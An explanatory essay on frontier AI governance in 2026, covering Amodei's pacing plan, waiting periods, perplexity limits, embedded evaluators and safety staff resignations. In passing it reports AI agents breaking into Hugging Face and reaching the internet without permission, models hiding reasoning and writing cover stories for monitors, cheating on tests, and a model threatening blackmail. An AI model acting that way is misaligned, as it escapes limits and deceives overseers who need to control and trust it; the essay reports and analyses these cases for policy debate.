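International bodies and their large projects take a long time to build. Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, the IAEA opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it most of its inspection work, came into force in 1970. CERN's governing council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and researchers switched it on in 2008. By comparison, OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

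Narrow agreements can be reached much faster. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. An incident channel or a common test for loss of control could come first, and inspections later. OpenAI suggested a similar sequence in 2023, in which companies could voluntarily adopt parts of a future agency's rules and individual countries could then enforce them. Starting with narrow agreements answers the objection about speed for the early steps, but not for limits on training, which depend on verification that nobody has yet tried at scale.

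Another worry about a joint laboratory is that whoever controlled it might control the most powerful technology in the world. It would have no rival to expose its mistakes, and thieves would need to break into only one place. Several governments could share control, so that none could act alone to order a training run or copy the weights. But this would protect people better from one greedy government than from a group of governments that agreed to exclude everyone else. It also wouldn't protect them from a misaligned model inside the laboratory. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that the future can't be good if a few institutions control most of the capability, which is hard to reconcile with the joint government project that OpenAI suggested in 2023.

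A company can also use the distant prospect of an agency as a reason to carry on in the meantime. Bengio told the Security Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because the race is "the product of choices". Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains that talk of existential risk draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as military AI used to kill. The executives can answer that they did pause some work in 2026 and that one company can't slow its rivals. The second answer holds for an international limit on training, but a company doesn't need a treaty to tell a foreign safety institute how many chips it has, what it plans to train on them and when one of its models escapes.

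## Slowing the pace and admitting outside evaluators

A company can slow down without waiting for a treaty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, without asking them to stop training. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have.

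### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei's first reason is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. His second is that he feared this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little damage, but he argued that a swarm of similarly misaligned but more capable agents could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

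That scenario assumes misalignment stays the same while capabilities grow. OpenAI's later tests give some reason to doubt this, since Astra ignored the tempting targets that GPT-5.6 Sol had often pursued. But the problem had not gone away. Eight days after Amodei published his essay, another OpenAI research model reached the internet without permission.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

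1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors lasting, employee-like access to its systems and practices.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

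Anthropic committed to taking the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei says the second step needs government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, even if they do it for safety reasons.

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had already called for a pause of at least six months. Amodei thinks this made little sense then, because nobody could say how to use the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much better subjects. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The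 delay would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

He is right about much of the laboratory work. Researchers could hardly have detected models' unspoken suspicion of being tested before models had it. But other preparations did not need capable models. Secure chips for verifying an agreement may take up to four years to develop, and Congress still has not passed a frontier safety law. Governments could have used the time after 2023 to make a later slowdown easier to enforce.

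### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed to

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and pledged that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Hassabis also expressed support. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that only Altman added a commitment to his endorsement. None of these replies included a speed, a date or a model that the company would hold back.

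Progress did not visibly slow in the following weeks. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, though such self-reports are weak evidence.

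Anthropic also released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, says Anthropic and OpenAI both defended their continued releases by saying they had promised to moderate the pace, not to stop. That is consistent with the September essay. It also means outsiders need a measure of pace to tell whether a company has kept its word.

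### Five principles for a law

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises what each would require:

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally |
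| Testing and auditing | Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company with employee-like access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A powerful new model waits 60 to 90 days before it may help to build a more advanced one |
| Pacing | Companies meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further |

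The measure in the first row and the power to halt development, which Amodei now wants the government to have, both apply before a model is finished, so together they close the gap in his comparison with aircraft.

In other passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei calls for a federal law setting minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas. Complying with it would not protect a company from being sued if it failed to take reasonable care. He adds that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

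Mowshowitz supports these positions but asks who would decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. A company could write one document to satisfy the law and use another for its real decisions. He says Anthropic already has two, a compliance framework for California's SB 53 and its own scaling policy. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the company to submit the internal document, and embedded evaluators could check which one the staff follow.

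### What a waiting period does to self-improvement

Anthropic is trying a short wait of its own. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), when a new model is more capable than any before it, the company waits 14 days before using it to help develop later models, except for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one, and under his proposed law a qualified agency could extend it.

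Suppose each new model requires 100 days of research at today's speed, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor. Assume also that training takes no extra time and that, during a wait, the company continues its research with the newest model it is allowed to use.

Without a wait, the intervals between models are 100 days, 67 days, 44 days and so on. Their sum never exceeds

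100 × (1 + 1/1.5 + 1/1.5² + …) = 300 days

On paper, then, the company would build any number of models within 300 days. In reality, training runs and experiments take time however clever the researchers are. The table gives the day on which each model would be ready:

| Model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 167 | 171 | 187 | 197 |
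| 3 | 211 | 220 | 251 | 263 |
| 4 | 241 | 255 | 296 | 316 |
| 5 | 260 | 279 | 330 | 358 |
| 6 | 274 | 297 | 359 | 387 |

Anthropic's 14-day rule delays the sixth model by 23 days, a 60-day wait delays it by 85 days, and a 90-day wait delays it by 114 days. So the proposed law would give people about three or four more months in this case, far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The rest of that time would have to come from the other principles, especially the safety thresholds.

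An advantage of the wait is that it adds little delay when human researchers do nearly all of a company's work. If each model made research only 10% faster than the last, the sixth would arrive after 479 days without a wait and after 506 days with a 60-day wait.

But a 60-day wait does not guarantee 60 days to study each model before the next one is ready. With a 60-day wait, the sixth model is ready 28 days after the fifth, while people are still studying the fifth. With a 90-day wait, they would be studying three models at once. A law could prevent this overlap by forbidding a company to train a successor until the wait was over, but that would be a much harsher rule.

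Anthropic's recent schedule suggests that this overlap is realistic. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August–September and one in September–October. If a 60-day rule had applied to all three, the second might have been ready before the first could help with anything.

The exemption for safety work is sensible because developers want to use the best available model to look for faults, but it also creates a loophole. A new method for training a model to follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful, and a better tool for running alignment experiments can also run capability experiments. Someone inside the company would have to check how the model was used, which is one reason the plan starts with evaluators.

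### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day as Part 2, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes evolving limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

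Their other principle, that developers should demonstrate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, is meant to let companies continue development without penalising the more cautious ones. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same. This is a strong commitment, but a company that broke it would probably believe it was still in control.

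In his accompanying post on X, Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes him as adding that this was not a natural position for him to be excited about.

### Measuring a model by its perplexity

The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity. This is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token.

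A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20% has a log-perplexity of 0.80 and a perplexity of e^0.80, or about 2.2. Raising the last probability to 25% lowers the log-perplexity to 0.73. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero.

Pachocki published these scores for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code. The third column converts each score into the model's average probability for the correct token (a geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms:

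| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | Capability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive written reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The last row explains much of the proposal. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities in that window, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. A perplexity limit could stop developers before they reach a capability nobody has thought to measure. It would also account for gains from better training methods, which a limit on computing power misses. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of such methods as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring are unlikely to keep up.

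He concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses. Laboratories use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

If that floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.66 removes two-fifths. Equal falls in the score would represent larger gains in ability as the score neared the floor, and regulators wouldn't know how large.

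Perplexity scores are hard to compare, partly for technical reasons. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.80, the second has 1.00, because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens. Measuring error per byte would remove this difference. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Suleyman suggested this when Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base. Microsoft's score is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft could use OpenAI's test data and divides text in the same way, an advantage other companies lack.

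Perplexity's most serious weakness as a safety limit is that it doesn't capture the effects of later training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The later model was far more capable, mainly because OpenAI had taught it to reason step by step. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more dangerous agent. Pachocki and Altman accept that perplexity needs to be used alongside other measures.

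Pachocki names no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He says a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, might justify passing the limit. OpenAI also leaves enforcement and penalties open. Amodei's plan, by contrast, gives a number of days, but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. The two proposals would be stronger together, with a measurement that triggers the wait and a government agency that enforces it.

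### How embedded evaluators would work

In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Outside testers usually see a finished model shortly before release, whereas embedded evaluators could read the company's alerts, ask its engineers about them, and follow a problem from one training run to the next.

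An outside evaluator might have used the warning signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in as evidence. An evaluator who saw the alert of 27 June could have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone had a message board, and reported the answer to senior managers. But an evaluator without the power to stop the tests would still have depended on those managers to act.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic calls the comparison imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. American bank examiners work for the government and can demand records. Their agencies can order a bank to change its conduct, but the examiners keep most of their findings confidential. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, may publish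 their findings but cannot give orders.

Even examiners with legal powers can fail to get problems fixed in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, a Federal Reserve review found that the Fed's own supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. At 500 items a day each, six evaluators would need more than three weeks to read the agents' 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident alone. They can use AI to help them read, but then they need to know how reliable it is.

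### What Anthropic and OpenAI have arranged

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of the outside evaluator METR had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

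This is a large improvement on METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes those tests as informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, in which METR had no right to disclose its findings to outsiders.

Only METR has this highest level of access. Evaluators at Anthropic's middle level receive less information but can still publish without approval. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report at this lowest level.

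OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

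On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Organisation | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can redact evidence, though not simply because it is unfavourable |
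| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Uses interpretability to monitor and correct training runs | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Under the rules on interviews, Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI selects, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. If an engineer told Apollo about a serious problem, readers might therefore learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

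Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes that Apollo can consult code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed models, periods and questions. Few outsiders had comparable access a year earlier, but this isn't what Altman pledged. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of embedding evaluators. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, makes a similar criticism in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it may still meet the pledge.

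METR's November report on Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of access. The investigation began before the embedding programme and was separate from it. METR used data on unreleased models, without which the acceleration would have been much harder to see. But Anthropic redacted a good deal of the report, including METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

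His reason is good, and it will apply to many of the most important findings. At present, the company decides which outsiders see the complete evidence. A government agency could instead receive the full version in confidence, as bank regulators do, while the public reads the redacted one.

### The share sale

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, between Amodei's two essays. Some critics regard the September essay as marketing for the sale, because warning about dangerous AI also advertises how powerful the company's own models are. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

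That sentence matters more than the timing. It does not prove that Amodei was insincere, because lawyers write prospectuses cautiously to keep investors from suing over broken promises. But it does mean that in September he was proposing a policy for the industry and had not committed Anthropic to a slower schedule. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which is a lot of time to give up for publicity when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

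Being a public company may also make openness harder. Mowshowitz thinks securities law could prevent Anthropic from publishing its own perplexity scores before 14 December, when a restricted period after its first public share sale ends. Microsoft, also a public company, published a score, but it had not just gone public.

### Who sets the speed

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objects to the companies setting their own pace. Anthropic chose the six-week and 14-day periods itself, and it will decide in January whether it has made enough progress to begin training. OpenAI chooses its evaluators and agrees on the questions they may ask.

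Amodei argues that voluntary steps should lead to a law. He also believes in what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Altman's quick pledge on evaluators suggests that this pressure works, but OpenAI's narrower agreements two months later show that a rival can adopt a practice in name without all of its substance. A law could set one definition of employee-like access for all companies.

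Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, worries about the regulator instead. He complains, Freedom Bunker reports, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Courts and fixed time limits could restrain an agency that delayed models for political reasons, but they would also let companies contest justified delays.

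### Measures and dangers of different sizes

Mowshowitz thinks the plan is far too weak for the danger that Amodei describes. In his view, it assumes that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small, which Amodei asserts without giving a reason. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz doubts that the company would recognise when to stop.

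Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Mowshowitz asks him to separate these reasons by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, the main obstacle is verification, and governments should spend heavily on it. If he would not, his case rests on the claim that safety research can succeed in the time available, which his critics most want him to defend.

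Others doubt that governments should impose a slowdown yet. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes first defining the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The group is unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks, and recommends preparations that would be worthwhile either way, such as better verification technology.

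This approach would do less damage if the fears turn out to be exaggerated, but it requires someone to recognise the threshold in time. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. METR's team had not expected so much acceleration.

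### Rivals who do not join

A company that slows down may fall behind. Google kept releasing models during the autumn. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. Trump also rejected a slowdown.

Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. In the worked example, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the sixth model by about three or four months. The United States could accept that delay and keep part of its lead if Chinese developers did not use the time to catch up by copying American models or buying more chips. Amodei therefore combines pacing with export controls.

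A waiting period would be harder for a single American company to accept, because three or four months may be its whole lead over its domestic rivals. It therefore makes much more sense as a law for all American developers than as a voluntary rule for one. Anthropic's 14-day wait would set the company back about three weeks by the sixth model, which may be close to the longest delay a company will accept while its competitors carry on.

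## What current and former safety staff say

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Outsiders can't tell how close the company is to that point, but employees see more. Since 2024, several people at OpenAI and Anthropic have each publicly questioned one of three reassurances: that researchers are solving the problem, that the work gets enough resources, and that the company would stop if it had to.

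### Seven departures and what the executives were saying

The table puts each statement beside what the speaker's chief executive, or in one case his company, told the public at about the same time.

| Date | Staff member | What he said | The chief executive or company | Reassurance in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it | Enough resources |
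| June 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first | Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised in Seoul to stop in the extreme case | The company would stop |
| September 2024 | William Saunders, OpenAI | Nobody knew how to keep AGI safe and under control | Altman was confident of reaching superintelligence, possibly in "a few thousand days" | The problem is being solved |
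| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI | No frontier laboratory was ready for AGI | Two weeks later, Altman said OpenAI now knew what to do to build it | The problem is being solved |
| January 2025 | Steven Adler, OpenAI | No laboratory had solved alignment, and racing made a solution in time less likely | Within a day, Altman promised to bring some releases forward | The problem is being solved |
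| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | It was hard to let values govern actions | Days later, Amodei spoke of "incredible" commercial pressure | The company would stop |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly | Four days later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down | The company would stop |

Leike is the best witness on resources because he led the team that needed them. He wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, which agrees with what Kahn's sources said about the 20% pledge. Altman's reply did not dispute this. In August 2024 Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, told Fortune that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and now had about 16. Several had resigned, so the fall doesn't prove the company meant to cut the work. NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat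 to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*, a 2025 CNBC story, describes similar pressure across the industry, based on interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals. Some were former employees who said that products came ahead of research and safety checks.

Saunders gave the most concrete evidence, telling a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. He had resigned because he lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. The day before he testified, OpenAI announced that its safety committee would become an independent board committee that excluded Altman and could delay releases. The change addresses part of his complaint, but a committee that can delay releases does not necessarily control what happens during training.

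Brundage contradicted OpenAI less than the table may suggest. He wrote that its leaders would probably agree that nobody was ready, and that whether they would be ready in time was a separate question. He left mainly to publish more freely, and OpenAI said it supported his decision. Adler's complaint was also about the whole industry. He wrote that even a laboratory that wants to develop AGI responsibly faces rivals who can cut corners to catch up. Amodei made much the same argument 20 months later.

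Sharma's letter is the weakest evidence of the seven. He had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, and he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He had seen how hard it was for the organisation to live by its values, but he did not name a decision that it got wrong. Nothing in the letter links it to Anthropic's decision two weeks later to weaken its promise to pause.

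### OpenAI's exit agreements

On the day Leike published his criticism, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox one reason so few former OpenAI employees had spoken out. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although by his estimate the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

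Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. Chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely, so he may have been telling the truth, but the threat was still real to the people who received it.

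OpenAI soon released former employees from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual, and said it would remove the term from future exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to regulators, which would be illegal. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such disclosures.

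Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said that people who had signed these agreements were free to disclose that they had done so and to raise safety concerns.

According to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy by July 2025. California's SB 53 has since given some legal protection to employees who report serious dangers. Staff still have to keep trade secrets, so they can say they are worried about a model but often can't publish the test result that worried them.

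### Two letters, two years apart

Thirteen people signed the "Right to Warn" letter of 4 June 2024, which grew out of the dispute over exit agreements. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories listed loss of control among the risks of AI. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, let staff report concerns anonymously to the board and to outsiders, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail.

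OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. Neel Nanda, who signed under his own name, explained that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, his former employer. He signed to support the right to speak, so his signature should not be read as an alarm.

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter that asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible, was far less rebellious. It had more than 1,100 signatories at launch. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, they included Jared Kaplan, another co-founder of Anthropic, and Meta's chief AI scientist, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. They warned that competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours, Fortune (2026) reports.

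Employees risk little by signing a letter that their chief executive has also signed, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of dissent. The signatures do show that many people who build these systems think the companies may need to slow down but lack the means to coordinate it. Some in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses that summer. Roon, a popular commentator who is widely believed to work at OpenAI, joked about a "success story" and suggested acting next time before any "absurd loss of control events".

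### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's answer

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, not safety, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, so his account of the two companies is first-hand, but his views on alignment carry no special authority. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic did understand the stakes, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first.

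In a thread quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that executives and senior researchers phrase things to sound sensible in the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If that is true, they are less confident in the remedies they offer in public than they sound. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but Evan Hubinger replied to him publicly within a day.

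Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about how seriously staff take the danger. He added that current models do not threaten extinction and that the company was making a sincere effort. But he admitted that it did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to solve the problem. His admission is stronger evidence than the resignation that prompted it, because he knows the research, still works there, and was speaking against his employer's commercial interest. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also covers the exchange.

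Coxon told Axios that he had never known Anthropic to compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. But he expected that it would have to as competition intensified, for example by skipping steps in overseeing its models. He considered Anthropic's safety work sincere but thought that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

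Amodei accepted much of this in an essay four days later. But Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has said it will put safety before speed when the two conflict.

### The Axios report on unreleased models

Mills (2026) gives the most alarming account of opinion inside the companies, though it is one of the hardest to check. Her article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

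Mills had more than two dozen sources, a large number for a story of this kind, but all of those who described the internal debates were anonymous, and some were outside the companies. "Many" was their impression of what colleagues thought, not a count. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the report included no response from executives to the specific charge that they would choose profits over safety.

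Both companies replied to Mills. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the hardest safety work lay ahead, and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Its point about internal models is a good answer to staff who would solve the problem by never releasing the strongest models, since the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in was internal.

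VandeHei and Allen write that Amodei used his essay of 30 November to confirm some of the reporting. He confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining its next model. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that the next generation needs a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had when it made the decision. That is a significant admission, but it concerns a model that does not exist yet. He denied that an incident had caused the delay. He did not confirm that existing models were unsafe to release, and Anthropic released two frontier models that month.

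OpenAI's own disclosures strongly support the claim that some of its internal models are not fit for release. The company had already reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The claims about how many employees share this view, and about deliberate cover stories, still rest on anonymous sources whose evidence no outsider has seen.

Anthropic has also answered the older complaint about resources. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring and is now moving more than 100 others. That is at least four times the size of the OpenAI team Leike led, though some of the work is protecting the company's secrets from thieves. For example, Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal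 systems.

### Leike and Hubinger on how hard alignment is

Leike, who left OpenAI in frustration, has become one of the more optimistic people in the field. His early 2026 post *Alignment is not solved* has the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". In 2025 he was nervous because models trained heavily by reward were cheating on tests and deceiving people. He wrote an internal memo about this at Anthropic, which he says has not held up well.

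His main evidence is automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, for example by threatening to shut it down, and a third judges the result. Anthropic's scores improved a lot between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Fairly simple changes to the training data had worked. Cases of an agent turning against the people it works for fell to almost nothing from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

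Anthropic's later work with the J-lens makes that last result less reassuring. When researchers switched off Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of suspecting a test, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Leike had considered whether such suspicion explained the overall progress and judged that it played a fairly minor part. He may be right on average but have been too confident about blackmail.

Hubinger made the opposite case in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted in November 2025 from a document for his colleagues. He agrees with Leike that current models are mostly well aligned. He thinks this is because people can still read what a model did and correct it. In early 2024 he had estimated the chance that each of three possible sources of misalignment would prove catastrophic:

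| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
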